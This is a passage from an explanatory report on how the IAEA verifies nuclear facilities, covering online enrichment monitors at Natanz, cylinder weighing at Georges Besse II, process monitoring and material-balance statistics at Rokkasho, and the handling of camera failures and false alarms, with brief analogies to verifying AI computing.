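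Boyer and colleagues proposed combining these inspections with mailbox declarations of every cylinder connected to the plant. Cameras at the feed and withdrawal stations would show whether the operator hurriedly disconnected a cylinder after hearing that inspectors were coming.

### Measuring enrichment through a pipe

The IAEA's first installed monitor, the continuous enrichment monitor (CEMO), sat on a low-pressure pipe near the cascades and performed the pass-or-fail test. *Developments in Safeguards as Applicable to Urenco's Enrichment Plants* (Baker, Dekker and colleagues) reports trials of it at Capenhurst in England and at Almelo. By 2019, Capenhurst had removed its monitor and was waiting for a replacement.

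A portable version measured uranium-235 by its gamma rays and total uranium by the X-rays the uranium gave off when exposed to a radioactive source. The IAEA used it at a plant in Portsmouth, Ohio, to check that the United States was diluting highly enriched uranium from its surplus stocks (*IAEA Verification Experiment at the Portsmouth Gaseous Diffusion Plant*).

The newer online enrichment monitor (OLEM) measures the actual enrichment and needs no radioactive source. It sits outside the cascade halls, on a header where the gas pressure is about 40 torr, or a twentieth of atmospheric pressure. March-Leuba, Garner and colleagues (2016), in *On Line Enrichment Monitor (OLEM) UF6 Tests for 1.5” Sch40 SS Pipe*, give two reasons for this location. The pipe there holds more gas, so the signal is stronger, and operators are less secretive about its pressure than about the pressure nearer the centrifuges.

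The monitor combines three measurements:

1. A detector counts gamma rays with an energy of 186,000 electronvolts, which come from uranium-235. The count shows how much uranium-235 is in the pipe.
2. A gauge measures the gas pressure. If the pressure doubles, so does the gamma count, even though the enrichment is the same.
3. Sensors on the outside of the pipe measure temperature. Warm gas is thinner than cold gas at the same pressure, so it gives a lower count.

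Pressure and temperature together give the density of the gas, and therefore the total amount of uranium. The enrichment is proportional to the gamma count, minus background radiation, divided by the density:

ε = K × (R − B) / ρ

Here ε is the enrichment in percent, R is the count rate, B is the background and ρ is the density. The constant K depends on the pipe, the detector and the counting method, so technicians have to determine it with gas of known enrichment.

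March-Leuba and colleagues did this at Oak Ridge National Laboratory. With 4.62% enriched gas at 45.6 torr, their detector registered 8.6 counts a second above background. The gas density was about 0.87 kg per cubic meter and K was 0.467, which gives an enrichment of 0.467 × 8.6 / 0.87 = 4.6%.

That result had to be close, because they used this gas to determine K. The other gases are a better test. The last column below gives the same formula's result for the highest-pressure reading of each gas, assuming room temperature.

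| Actual enrichment | Pressure (torr) | Counts per second above background | Calculated enrichment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.71% | 48.5 | 1.4 | 0.72% |
| 2.97% | 42.5 | 5.4 | 3.1% |
| 6.0% | 57.0 | 14.1 | 6.1% |
| 93.7% | 14.9 | 60.9 | About 100% |

The last reading has a large error. The pressure measurement was uncertain by about 1 torr, which is 7% of the total at such a low pressure. An error of that size would matter for accounting, but the reading is still accurate enough to distinguish this gas from reactor fuel. The constant K was uncertain by 1.3% to 2.6%, depending on the counting method.

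Uranium deposits on the inside of the pipe are a bigger problem in a working plant. *Advancing The On-Line Enrichment Monitor (OLEM) Capability* (Ely, Guerrero and colleagues, 2021) explains that the deposits emit the same gamma rays as the gas, so the detector cannot tell the two apart. But the signal from the deposits stays the same when the gas pressure changes. Suppose the detector registers 6 counts a second at 20 torr and 10 at 40 torr. A straight line through those two readings reaches 2 counts a second at zero pressure, and those 2 counts must come from the deposits and background radiation in the room.

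The IAEA can estimate the background from pressure changes in the header without interfering with the plant, because the pressure changes anyway when the operator attaches or removes cylinders. If the pressure hardly varies, analysts can instead estimate the background from the operator's declared enrichment. That makes the check partly circular, because an operator could hide a false declaration in the background, at least until the enrichment changed.

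The developers have since built a prototype, described in *A Next Generation On-Line Enrichment Monitor (OLEM) Prototype*, to deal with the deposits. The IAEA and the US Pacific Northwest National Laboratory have also been testing a successor called UGES, according to the American Nuclear Society's *IAEA, PNNL test new uranium enrichment monitor*.

### The monitor at Natanz

The IAEA first used OLEM in January 2016, at Iran's enrichment plant at Natanz. In a 2015 agreement with six major powers and the European Union, Iran had promised not to enrich uranium above 3.67%. The monitor continuously measured the uranium-235 and total uranium in the gas flowing out of the cascades and calculated the enrichment from them.

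Until then, inspectors had to take samples and ship them to Austria, and results could take three weeks or longer. Now they could read the enrichment level on site, and a computer in a sealed cabinet stored the results and transmitted encrypted data. The equipment could run on batteries. Sealed boxes, special tubing between them and a special paint were meant to reveal tampering.

OLEM reduced the need for samples, but the IAEA kept taking some because its laboratories could measure enrichment more precisely. The IAEA published no accuracy figure for the monitor when it announced the installation.

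The best published accuracy figure from a commercial setting comes from a related instrument that Los Alamos National Laboratory tested with URENCO. *Field Trial of LANL On-Line Advanced Enrichment Monitor for UF6 GCEP* reports that its readings were normally within 1% of the true value, although readings from the version without a radioactive source sometimes jumped. If OLEM did as well at Natanz, it would have measured gas at the 3.67% limit to within about 0.04 percentage points. With a relative error of 3%, closer to the Oak Ridge results, it would have been off by about 0.1 points. Either accuracy is good enough to detect a move to 5% or 20% quickly, but settling a dispute about 3.7% would require laboratory analysis.

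Iran had much of the IAEA's equipment removed in 2022. VOA reported that by May 2023, real-time monitors were running on the centrifuge lines at Natanz and Fordow that enriched uranium up to 60%.

A monitor on the header measures only the gas that reaches it. If an operator drew off highly enriched uranium inside the hall, through a pipe the IAEA didn't know about, the readings could look normal. The IAEA therefore still needs unannounced visits. Because enrichment is a proportion, it also needs weights to work out how much uranium the plant has processed.

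### Weighing the cylinders in France

Georges Besse II, in southern France, is one of the largest centrifuge plants in the world. Its cylinders rest on load cells, sensors that track their weight as they fill or empty. In principle, the uranium going in must equal the uranium coming out, and the same is true of the uranium-235:

F = P + T

F × x_F = P × x_P + T × x_T

F, P and T are the weights of uranium in the feed, product and tails, and each x is the enrichment of the corresponding stream. Inspectors who know all three weights and two of the enrichments can calculate the third.

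For example, 1,000 kg of natural uranium at 0.711% contains 7.11 kg of uranium-235. If the plant turns it into 80 kg of product and 920 kg of tails at 0.34%, the tails contain 3.13 kg. The other 3.98 kg must be in the product, so the product is enriched to 5.0%.

The calculated product enrichment is accurate only if the tails figure is. If the operator reported 0.30% for the tails instead of 0.34%, the calculation would give 5.4% for the product. Inspectors therefore still take their own samples.

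Vial, Ganzorig and colleagues (2021), in *The New Verification Approach Based on Continuous Collection and Analysis*, explain how the French authorities and the two inspectorates protected the plant's secrets. The operator provides load-cell data only every ten minutes, because more frequent data could reveal commercial information and details of the centrifuges. Inspectors lose little, since a cylinder takes far longer than ten minutes to fill. The data also pass through a diode, which lets data travel only out of the plant, so malicious software on the inspectors' computers could not reach it.

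Any undeclared cylinder at a feed station would get lighter as it emptied, and its weight would upset the balance. Before continuous weighing, inspectors could only count the connected cylinders during a visit and compare the number with the operator's mailbox declaration. They could not be sure these were the declared cylinders, because cylinders had no unique identification. Vial and colleagues say that continuous weighing makes undeclared feed dramatically more likely to be detected, but they give no figure.

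The IAEA has used the new approach since November 2020. It stopped its scheduled monthly inspections, and the operator no longer has to hold cylinders until inspectors have had a chance to check them. IAEA person-days fell by 60%, but Euratom's did not fall. Euratom's inspectors come more often than the IAEA's, maintain the computer system, and carry out physical checks that the IAEA then authenticates. An inspectorate without such a partner would probably save fewer person-days.

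The IAEA also kept its unannounced visits, because the weight readings come from the operator's own equipment. Inspectors check which feed stations are occupied and take gas samples from the headers to confirm that the data they received between visits were genuine.

### Stations that identify and measure cylinders

An unattended cylinder verification station would give the IAEA measurements that don't depend on the operator's instruments. The station identifies each cylinder and measures the enrichment of the uranium inside, along with the amounts of uranium-235 and total uranium. It could do this for every cylinder entering or leaving an enrichment plant.

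*Field Trial of an Unattended Verification Station for UF6 Cylinders* describes the first long trial, at a Westinghouse fuel factory in South Carolina. *An Unattended Verification Station for UF6 Cylinders* (Smith, Miller and colleagues, 2017) analyzes measurements of more than 200 cylinders and examines whether the station could record a radiation "fingerprint" of each one. Inspectors could repeat the measurement later, and if it matched, probably nobody had removed any material.

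*Gamma-Ray Enrichment Analysis of Field-Trial Data from an Unattended Cylinder Verification Station* (McDonald, Zalavadia and colleagues, 2022) reports a second trial at a fuel factory, in 2019, which compared several gamma detectors on 268 cylinders. The uranium in the cylinders ranged in enrichment from below the natural level to 4.95%. Fuel factories receive the same type of cylinder that enrichment plants fill with product, so the trials are a fair test of the measurement. They are weaker evidence of how a station would handle an enrichment plant's full traffic, which also includes feed and tails.

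### Choosing the boundary and the quantity

These systems protect the centrifuges by measuring uranium where it enters or leaves the sensitive area and giving the IAEA only an agreed quantity. That quantity is the enrichment of the mixed gas at the header, and a cylinder's weight every ten minutes at Georges Besse II. Neither measurement requires anyone to see how a centrifuge works, although both reveal something about the plant's output. An AI company would likewise have to decide which measurements of its computing it could share without exposing its models.

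The agreed quantity also limits what inspectors can detect. A pass-or-fail test at 20% revealed very little about a plant, but it could not detect an operator secretly making extra reactor-grade uranium. For inspectors to detect this at Georges Besse II, the operator had to share far more data than the negotiators had asked for in 1983.

Where inspectors collect the data also matters. The designers of the system at Georges Besse II considered it unrealistic to split the signal from each load cell, so they took the data from the controllers next in line. Vial and colleagues report that protecting even this connection against cyberattack took considerable effort and money. They conclude that other plants could take the data from their central control system instead, provided the inspectorates receive it continuously and in real time. That would be simpler, but the data would first pass through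 more of the operator's equipment, so inspectors might have to visit more often to check that it was authentic.

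## Monitoring a large reprocessing plant at Rokkasho

A reprocessing plant cuts up spent reactor fuel, dissolves it in acid, and separates the plutonium from the uranium and the waste. Inspectors can count the fuel assemblies that arrive, but after that the material is a liquid in pipes and tanks behind heavy shielding.

The reprocessing plant at Rokkasho, in northern Japan, is the largest under IAEA safeguards and is designed to process 800 tonnes of spent fuel a year. Its operator, Japan Nuclear Fuel, began building it in 1993 and hoped to finish in 1997, according to the International Panel on Fissile Materials' *Japan's never ending reprocessing saga* (2023). Tests with spent fuel between 2006 and 2008 exposed problems in the process that turns liquid waste into glass. New safety rules followed the 2011 Fukushima accident.

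The plant was still unfinished in September 2026, according to nuclear-news' *Japan aims to increase its reliance on nuclear power, but headwinds remain* (2026). The official deadline, after 27 postponements, is the end of March 2027. Jiji Press' *Japan Faces Tough Road Ahead over N-Fuel Reprocessing Plant* (2026) reports that the governor of the surrounding prefecture predicts the operator will definitely miss it, while the national government stands by the date.

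The International Panel on Fissile Materials' *New provisional operation plan for Rokkasho* (2026) reports that the operator expects to process its first 70 tonnes between October 2027 and March 2028, and 400 tonnes, half the plant's annual design capacity, in the year from April 2030. The evidence about safeguards at Rokkasho therefore comes from construction and tests, not from routine operation.

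### How much plutonium could go missing unnoticed

At full capacity the plant would separate about 6.6 tonnes of plutonium a year, according to the International Panel on Fissile Materials' *Japan's Rokkasho reprocessing plant, 25 years behind schedule, delayed again* (2023). That is about 825 significant quantities. The operator's plan implies that spent fuel is about 0.8% plutonium, so a round figure of 8 tonnes, which assumes 1%, would be too high.

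Inspectors compare what went into the plant with what came out and what is still there. The difference is the material unaccounted for (MUF):

MUF = (opening stock + receipts) − (shipments and waste + closing stock)

If a plant starts a month with 50 kg of plutonium, receives 300 kg, sends out 290 kg and ends with 57 kg, then 3 kg is unaccounted for. Someone may have stolen it, but it may also be stuck in a pipe, or one of the four measurements may be slightly wrong.

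Suppose that measurement errors make a yearly balance uncertain by 1% of the throughput, or 66 kg (one standard deviation). Laboratories can analyze a single sample more accurately than that, but the balance also includes scrap, waste and material left in the equipment, so 1% is a reasonable assumption. The IAEA then has to choose how large a discrepancy should raise an alarm:

1. If nothing is missing, the calculated MUF will scatter around zero. It will exceed 1.645 × 66 = 109 kg only 5% of the time. An alarm threshold of 109 kg therefore gives a 5% chance of a false alarm.
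2. If the operator has taken some plutonium, the results will scatter around the amount taken. For 95% of them to exceed 109 kg, that amount has to be another 109 kg higher, or about 217 kg.

The test reliably detects only losses of at least 3.3 times the uncertainty, or 27 significant quantities in this case. If the operator took one significant quantity, 8 kg, the chance of an alarm would rise only from 5% to 6.4%. With 8 tonnes of plutonium, the uncertainty would be 80 kg and the detectable loss about 263 kg.

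To detect a loss of 8 kg with the same confidence, the IAEA would have to reduce the uncertainty to 2.4 kg, or 0.037% of the yearly throughput. The best instruments at Rokkasho measure the volume of liquid in a tank to within 0.05%, and volume is only one of the quantities that inspectors need.

Greenpeace's *Planning for failure* (2004) argued that the safeguards system planned for Rokkasho could not detect the diversion of large amounts of plutonium each year. Michael Ehinger and Shirley Johnson, a former IAEA inspector who helped develop the approach, accept part of this. In *Lessons Learned in International Safeguards* (2009), they write that everyone involved had always known that the available measurements could not statistically detect the loss of a significant quantity. They disagree with Greenpeace about whether other kinds of monitoring can make up for this weakness.

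### More frequent balances and better measurements

Drawing up the balance more often makes a sudden loss easier to detect. The IAEA planned to verify the material in process about every ten days, or 36 times a year. About 183 kg of plutonium would pass through the plant in each period, and 1% of that is 1.8 kg. By the same calculation as before, the IAEA could detect a loss of about 6 kg within one period.

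That figure is too optimistic, because 36 tests a year, each with a 5% chance of a false alarm, would produce nearly two false alarms a year on average. To keep the chance of any false alarm all year to 5%, the IAEA would have to raise its threshold, which would increase the detectable loss to about 8.5 kg.

The calculation also assumes that the uncertainty shrinks with the throughput, but however short the period, some plutonium is always in pipes, pumps and evaporators where nobody can measure it directly. The operator built scale models of an extraction column and an evaporator to derive formulas for estimating these amounts. Piping is harder to model, so *Designing and Operating for Safeguards* (Johnson and Ehinger, 2010) recommends compact plants with as little piping as possible.

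Frequent balances are much less useful against slow theft. An operator that took 8 kg evenly over the year would remove 0.22 kg in each period, about an eighth of the uncertainty. Adding up the periods helps with random errors, which partly cancel, but an error that always goes in the same direction accumulates. If a tank's calibration is wrong by 0.05%, the books will be wrong by 3.3 kg after a year.

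Better measurement can remove some of these errors. At a small reprocessing plant in Karlsruhe, Germany, the IAEA discovered that the operator was filtering its samples before analysis. The filters caught particles of undissolved fuel, so nobody measured the plutonium in those particles, which probably accounted for some of the discrepancies in the plant's records.

Since neither measure is enough, the IAEA also uses instruments to look for signs of the diversion itself, such as liquid leaving a tank when no transfer is due. This is process monitoring, which Johnson and Ehinger call the "center piece" of the approach at Rokkasho.

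### Following the material through the plant

Ehinger and Johnson list the equipment at each stage. The IAEA shares almost all of it, including everything in the table below, with the Japanese government's inspectorate, and some of it with the operator as well.

| Stage | Main equipment | Operator also uses it |
|---|---|---|
| Fuel pond | 12 cameras above the water, 6 under it, 16 radiation detectors | No |
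| Cutting up the fuel | 4 combined cameras and radiation detectors, plus a camera inside each cell | No |
| Empty fuel cladding | 3 neutron counters on each of two lines | Yes |
| Process tanks, most important | Precision pressure gauges on 12 vessels | No |
| Process tanks, others | Signals from 80 vessels | Yes |
| Waste glass | 3 neutron counters, cameras | No |
| Gloveboxes | 142 neutron detectors | Yes |
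| Finished canisters | Neutron and gamma detectors, scale, camera | No |
| Product store | Cameras, neutron detectors, a metal seal | No |

Up to 1,000 fuel assemblies could arrive at the fuel pond within 90 days, according to Halbig, Ianakiev and colleagues at Los Alamos National Laboratory, so a system that combines video with radiation data counts them as they pass. It works much like the bundle counters at CANDU reactors. Used metal parts from a reactor give off gamma rays but no neutrons, so the detectors can tell them from fuel. The underwater cameras show whether transport casks leave empty and whether anyone has put shielding around the detectors.

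Machines cut the fuel into short pieces and drop them into acid, which dissolves the fuel and leaves pieces of metal cladding, called hulls, with a little fuel still attached. Counters measure the neutrons from curium in the hulls, and the IAEA estimates the plutonium there from the ratio of plutonium to curium in the dissolved fuel. If the solution contains 200 grams of plutonium for every gram of curium (an illustrative ratio), half a gram of curium in the hulls implies 100 grams of plutonium. The estimate is wrong if the two elements dissolve at different rates. Experts were still debating whether they did so at Japan's older reprocessing plant at Tokai.

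The dissolved fuel flows into the input tank, where inspectors first measure precisely how much plutonium has entered the process. Until then, they have only the reactor operator's calculation.

Safeguards on the plutonium in waste glass end once the IAEA accepts that nobody can practically recover it. This gives a dishonest operator a reason to overstate how much plutonium went into the glass and keep the difference. The IAEA therefore estimates the plutonium in each canister, again from its curium. Water slows neutrons, so inspectors can also compare slow and fast neutrons to confirm that the canister holds solid glass and not a solution.

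The plant mixes the separated plutonium with uranium and turns the mixture into a powder for making new fuel. The powder passes through gloveboxes, sealed cabinets that workers reach into through built-in gloves. The 142 neutron detectors on these boxes show how much plutonium is in each box and whether it is moving as declared. The IAEA calibrated the detectors by putting known amounts of plutonium into the boxes.

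The canisters that hold the plant's product go through a measuring station twice, first empty and then full. The station weighs them to within 0.042%, identifies them with a camera and measures their plutonium. More detectors and cameras follow each canister down the corridor to the store. Two independent kinds of surveillance cover the store, so inspectors should rarely have to measure the canisters again.

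### Monitoring liquid in tanks

The pressure gauges on the tanks have to stay outside the shielding, so they are connected to thin pipes, called dip tubes, that run down into the liquid. Air bubbles slowly out of the bottom of each tube, and the pressure needed to push it out depends on the liquid's depth and density. The Japan Atomic Energy Agency's *Contributions to Safeguards and Further Efficiency* describes this method at Tokai. With two tubes of different lengths, inspectors can calculate both depth and density.

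The following figures are illustrative:

1. The tubes end half a meter apart in height, and the pressures in them differ by 6.4 kilopascals. Dividing that by gravity and by the half meter gives a density of about 1,300 kg per cubic meter.
2. The pressure in the deeper tube is 25.5 kilopascals above the pressure in the space over the liquid. At that density, the liquid must stand 2 meters above the end of the tube.
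3. The tank's calibration record shows that this level corresponds to 10 cubic meters.
4. A laboratory finds 2 grams of plutonium per liter in a sample, so the tank holds 20 kg.

The gauges provide the first three results continuously. They cannot provide the fourth, because they do not measure what is dissolved in the liquid.

Even without a sample, the gauges show where liquid goes. If one tank loses 500 liters, the next should gain 500. The IAEA's software checks that the volumes agree and compares how the volume changes during each transfer with a reference pattern for that tank. If a tank empties at the wrong speed or without a matching rise elsewhere, the software raises an alarm.

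Early in the process, the solution contains 2 grams of plutonium per liter, so a thief would have to remove 4,000 liters to get 8 kg, which would be hard to miss. The plant later concentrates the solution to 250 grams per liter, at which point 8 kg would fit into 32 liters. The gauge on a 1,000-liter tank could still detect that loss, since its error is about half a liter. To stay within that error, the thief would have to steal from more than 60 batches.

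The IAEA also tracks neptunium, another element in spent fuel. The operator declares how much of it should end up in each stream, including the waste, and inspectors compare this with what they find. If the operator secretly ran the process differently, neptunium could end up in a different stream than declared.

### The on-site laboratory

The operator's system draws samples of the solutions into small vials at 23 sampling benches, each serving up to 24 vessels, and sends the vials through pneumatic tubes at 20 meters a second. The IAEA uses the same system with its own vials, which it tracks with its own sensors. The sensors record how long each vial takes to arrive, so a delay could reveal that someone had stopped it on the way.

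Japan and the IAEA have jointly run a laboratory at the plant since 2005, according to Japan's Nuclear Regulation Authority. Japan's Nuclear Material Control Center explains that the two inspectorates analyze the samples independently so that each can reach its own conclusion. Inspectors get results much sooner than if they had to dry the samples and send them to Austria. The laboratory can also work with larger samples and return its waste to the plant.

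The sampling system is less useful for surprise checks because it can draw from only a few vessels at once, and samples have to be scheduled well in advance. The IAEA had intended to check the stock once a month but could not take enough samples at the same time. It switched to smaller checks about every ten days, scheduled for when most of the solution is in tanks it can measure.

### Designing safeguards into the plant

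The IAEA had learned at Tokai how hard it is to add safeguards to a finished plant. Its early attempts there were unusable or inadequate, and laying new data cables was nearly impossible. So it began work on Rokkasho in 1987, six years before construction. From 1988 to 1992, in a forum called LASCAR, more than 50 experts from five countries, the IAEA and the European Commission worked out how to safeguard such a large plant. Japan paid most of the cost.

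The early start helped less than it might have, because the IAEA could not yet say what it needed when the operator supplied preliminary designs. By the time it could, the operator's contracts made changes very difficult. In an interview with Cohen in *Safeguards for Reprocessing*, Johnson describes the plant's French design as "pretty much cast in stone", although the IAEA did get monitoring systems built in that nobody could have added later.

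The IAEA's computer system for combining all the data also came too late. The operator had to change the format of its declarations and how it sent them, and both changes were costly. An inspectorate for AI data centers would have less time, since companies build them much faster than Japan has built Rokkasho.

Inspectors also had to confirm that the operator had built what the drawings showed. They could not check everything, so they checked the most important features completely and sampled the rest. Of the hundreds of vessels in the plant, they judged slightly fewer than 100 relevant to safeguards. For the most important of these, they followed three full rounds of calibration, in which staff add known amounts of liquid and record the gauge readings. For the least important, they relied on the operator's data.

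This work had to be done before radioactive material passed through the cells, because nobody can enter many of them afterward. A European Commission laboratory developed a laser scanner that recorded the pipework in three dimensions, so that inspectors could look for changes later. Ehinger and Johnson wrote in 2009 that the scanner still needed modification before anyone could use it in the contaminated areas. Future calibrations will have to use different pipes from the original ones, which makes the results harder to compare.

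### Sharing equipment and verifying its data

LASCAR recommended sharing instruments to save money and space. For the 80 less important vessels, for example, the IAEA splits the signal from the operator's own sensors and sends one copy to its computer. But each party that shares an instrument has to be sure that the others cannot manipulate it. Johnson and Ehinger describe three risks:

- Someone could alter or replace the data on the way to the IAEA.
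- The operator could look at the IAEA's readings first and adjust its declaration to match them.
- The state could use its knowledge of the equipment to help the operator deceive the IAEA.

The IAEA uses seals and tamper-indicating boxes, encrypts the data, and can delay the release of readings until the operator has submitted its declaration. These measures don't help if the operator's sensor itself gives a false reading. Inspectors can check the sensor with a portable pressure gauge, take a random sample, or see whether readings from neighboring tanks agree.

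Most of the shared systems were installed with few or no such protections, and adding them later raised the total cost considerably. In one case, the IAEA dropped a plan to share the operator's equipment for measuring waste drums because it could not justify the cost of making the data trustworthy.

Ehinger and Johnson conclude from this experience that the IAEA, the state and the operator should each have their own instruments wherever possible. They suspect that IAEA-owned equipment might even have been cheaper in the end. But a plant has limited room for instruments. Chew, Emmer and colleagues report that the IAEA again plans extensive sharing of instruments at the plutonium fuel plant under construction next door.

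### Money and inspectors

Rokkasho has more than 50 measuring and monitoring systems and about 70 surveillance cameras. Johnson and Ehinger write that the IAEA alone cannot afford safeguards at a commercial plant of this size. Japan paid about 60% of the safeguards project's cost, according to Johnson's interview with Cohen, but neither she nor Ehinger gives the total. In its last phase, the project had a team of about 35, including experts whom governments provided for free.

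Japan also pays for its own inspectorate. The Nuclear Material Control Center's *Human and Financial Resources* lists 160 staff, including 30 inspectors and 40 chemical analysts, and a yearly budget of $30 million. These figures cover the center's work throughout Japan, so Rokkasho's share is smaller.

The Tokai reprocessing plant gives a rough idea of how much inspection Rokkasho needs. Whenever Tokai was running, the IAEA had one inspector there on each of three shifts, and more during the monthly stock check. Over a full year of operation, the shifts alone would take 1,095 person-days. Rokkasho can process eight times as much fuel as Tokai.

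Johnson says the central computer system at Rokkasho will replace four or five inspectors during full operation. If each inspector would otherwise have spent about 200 days a year at the plant, the system would save 800 to 1,000 person-days a year. Both figures are predictions, because the plant has never operated fully.

Even with better software, inspectors needed a lot of time to review the camera recordings, and Johnson and Ehinger think that other automated systems could have replaced some of the cameras. They still consider well-trained inspectors at the plant its most valuable safeguards resource.

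### What the tests revealed

The most serious fault was in the input tank. The designers had put sheaths around its dip tubes to keep them steady while the liquid was stirred. During tests before any spent fuel entered the plant, air from the tubes collected under the sheaths, and the gauges gave false pressure readings. At the IAEA's request, the operator cut the sheaths away, which took considerable time and money.

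The operator had already built and tested an exact copy of this tank elsewhere, but the problem was discovered only in the real plant. If nobody had noticed it, every batch of fuel could have been recorded with a similar error. More frequent balances cannot remove a constant error like this.

After the sheaths were removed and commissioning continued, the IAEA achieved its volume uncertainty of 0.05% on the most important vessels. Ehinger and Johnson do not report how much material was unaccounted for during the tests with spent fuel, or how many alarms were false. The tests therefore show that individual instruments can work well, but not how often the whole system would raise a false alarm.

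Experience at Tokai suggests that inspectors will have to investigate many unclear results. The IAEA introduced frequent material balances there in 1991, and inspectors regularly had to interpret the results and follow them up. A major problem was that the operator had no reliable figures for the uncertainty of its measurements, so the IAEA could not tell whether a discrepancy of a few kilograms was unusual.

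Because of the delays, the IAEA must pay to maintain and replace monitoring equipment at a plant that has yet to begin commercial operation. *Hardware and Software Upgrade for the Solution Measurement and Monitor System* (2014) describes an upgrade of the tank monitoring six years after the tests with spent fuel ended. If the plant processes its first commercial fuel in late 2027, the IAEA will have maintained the equipment for nearly 20 years after those tests.

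## Handling outages, equipment faults and false alarms

Instruments that run unattended for years are likely to break down, and some will raise false alarms. Each time, the inspectorate has to work out whether nuclear material could have moved in the meantime. The amount of work depends on what went wrong.

### Four events and how inspectors resolve them

In an equipment failure, a device stops working or works incorrectly. This doesn't always leave a gap in the record, because a second camera may cover the same pond. A loss of usable data does leave a gap, and it can happen even when the equipment works, such as when someone stacks crates in front of the lens. A surveillance result is inconclusive when inspectors have genuine pictures but cannot tell from them whether material moved. A false alarm is a signal of possible tampering or diversion that turns out to have an innocent cause.

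| Event | Example | First step | When inspectors have to measure again |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equipment failure | A camera's power supply burns out | Find out when the camera stopped and read its memory | If data are missing and nothing else covered the area |
| Loss of usable data | Pictures carry the wrong date | Try to reconstruct the correct times | If no other record fills the gap |
| Inconclusive result | A cask passes behind a crane | Check radiation detectors for the same minutes | If the other records don't settle the matter |
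| Possible false alarm | A seal reports that someone opened it | Compare the time with maintenance records | If nobody can confirm an innocent cause |

Suppose a camera over a spent fuel pond goes dead for two days. Inspectors can start with the cheapest checks and stop as soon as one of them rules out a removal:

1. Technicians read the status messages and the camera's memory to find out when it stopped and why. If a battery ran down, its voltage should have been falling beforehand.
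2. Inspectors look for another sensor that covered the same place. If a working radiation detector on the only route out registered nothing but background, no spent fuel left that way.
3. They ask the operator what the plant was doing, and compare the answer with crane logs, maintenance records and any record of a power cut. This evidence is weaker, because it comes from the party under inspection.
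4. If a removal is still possible, they count or measure the fuel again.

A short outage may not require remeasurement. If removing a cask takes at least 30 minutes in full view of the camera, a ten-minute gap is too short to conceal the removal.

Inspectors have to treat every alarm as a possible diversion until they find the cause, even though some causes are routine. The trade magazine Nuclear Engineering International describes an older electronic seal that recorded every opening of its housing as tampering. Technicians opened the housing only to change the batteries, but each change produced an alarm that someone had to match to a work record.

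Laboratory results can cause false alarms too. Inspectors wipe surfaces in enrichment plants to collect dust, and a few particles carried over from another sample could look like evidence of undeclared enrichment. The IAEA opened a clean laboratory in December 1995 partly to reduce this risk.

### The digital camera failures of 2000

Equipment faults can be difficult to diagnose. *Lessons Learned in Testing of Safeguards Equipment*, by Pepper, Farnitano and colleagues, describes failures in the IAEA's first digital cameras that continued for about two years before anyone found the cause.

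Before the IAEA approved the cameras in July 1998, they had run in field tests for a combined 170 months with a single failure, which the IAEA suspected was due to bad grounding. This was a short test. Even cameras that failed once every five years on average would have had about a 23% chance of failing at most once in that time.

Once installed, some cameras changed the dates and times of their pictures and lost their settings. A picture with the wrong time is hard to match to a crane log or a detector reading, so data could become unusable even while the camera kept taking pictures. The designer suspected an oscillator circuit, and new firmware released in December 1999 was meant to fix the problem, but cameras with the new firmware failed in the same way between March and June 2000.

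The IAEA's investigators then exposed cameras to magnetic pulses and to electrical and communication faults, but could not reproduce the symptoms. In August 2000, the Fraunhofer Institute in Germany bombarded a camera with neutrons and reproduced all of them. Neutrons can produce charged particles inside a chip, and the charge these particles leave behind can change the data stored in memory. Engineers call this a single event upset. The upset does not always damage the chip, so a camera whose clock has just been corrupted can show no fault when tested on a workbench.

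The IAEA's original specification did not mention radiation, so the developer did not design for it. The agency then installed cameras in places with high neutron levels during 2000. Pepper and colleagues blame incomplete requirements, inadequate testing, and a failure to check the specifications before putting equipment in a new environment.

Wyle Laboratories, a US testing company, later tested eight camera systems to find their limits. It had no written description of conditions in the plants and had to get the details by telephone. The systems worked in condensing humidity and at temperatures from −40 to 55 °C, and they survived one-second power dips and 2,000-volt surges. Radiation was the main exception. Neutrons from a reactor caused memory errors that the camera survived, but it stopped working when the neutron intensity was ten times higher. High gamma radiation caused errors it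 could not recover from.

Pepper and colleagues list four possible remedies and call none of them optimal:

- Move the electronics out of the radiation area.
- Use circuits that tolerate radiation.
- Put shielding around the camera.
- Redesign the system so that it keeps working despite frequent memory errors.

Moving the electronics creates a weakness, because the picture travels along a cable before the electronics can sign it. To reduce this risk, the IAEA installed 21 modules in 2019 that connect to miniature cameras in hot cells, the shielded rooms where plants handle highly radioactive material. The modules send a test signal along the cable and monitor its reflections, which change if someone cuts or taps the cable.

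The IAEA also took steps to make the cameras more resistant to neutrons and endorsed a software audit by the manufacturer. The United States gave the agency access to instruments for measuring conditions at a site before installing equipment there. Besides paying for the independent tests, the US support program spent over $500,000 finding and correcting the problems.

Pepper and colleagues give no failure rate for the cameras after these changes, and some radiation tests were still planned or under way when they wrote. Two of the five authors worked for Wyle, which had an interest in recommending more independent testing. Still, the history supports that recommendation, because a neutron test before 1998 would probably have revealed the fault.

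### Targets and results since 2014

In its implementation report for 2014, the IAEA said that its cameras, unattended monitoring systems and electronic seals had exceeded a target of 150 months between failures on average. This figure cannot show how well the earlier repairs worked, because the agency was also replacing its old cameras with its current model, more than 200 of them in 2014 alone.

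The target of 150 months between failures applies to whole systems, not to each component. The IAEA achieved it by duplicating parts, so that a single broken part did not stop the system. Individual parts may therefore have failed much more often.

In *The Safeguards Implementation Report for 2019* (2020), the IAEA uses a different measure, reporting availability above its 99% target. For the year to June 2025, it reports availability above 99.9% and says it has maintained this high level in recent years. It credits duplicate and modular equipment, along with preventive maintenance.

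| Period | Measure | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 2014 | Average time between system failures | Above the target of 150 months |
| 2019 | Share of system uses without a failure | Above the target of 99% |
| July 2024 to June 2025 | Availability | Above 99.9% |

The 2019 report defines availability as 1 minus the number of system failures divided by the number of system uses, whereas the term usually means the share of time for which equipment works and records usable data. By the report's formula, one failure in 100 uses gives 99% whether the system was out of action for an hour or for half a year. The formula also doesn't specify what counts as one use of a camera that runs all year. If the 2025 figure uses the same definition, it means fewer than one failure per 1,000 uses, which is impressive but doesn't show how long the outages lasted.

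To calculate availability as a share of time, one also needs to know how long repairs take:

availability = time between failures / (time between failures + time to repair)

A system that runs for 150 months between failures is available 99.3% of the time if technicians repair it within a month. If a fault goes unnoticed and the repair takes six months, availability falls to 96.2%. To reach 99.9%, technicians would have to restore the system within about four and a half days. At a remote plant, they could do that only if they visited very quickly or could fix the fault from Vienna.

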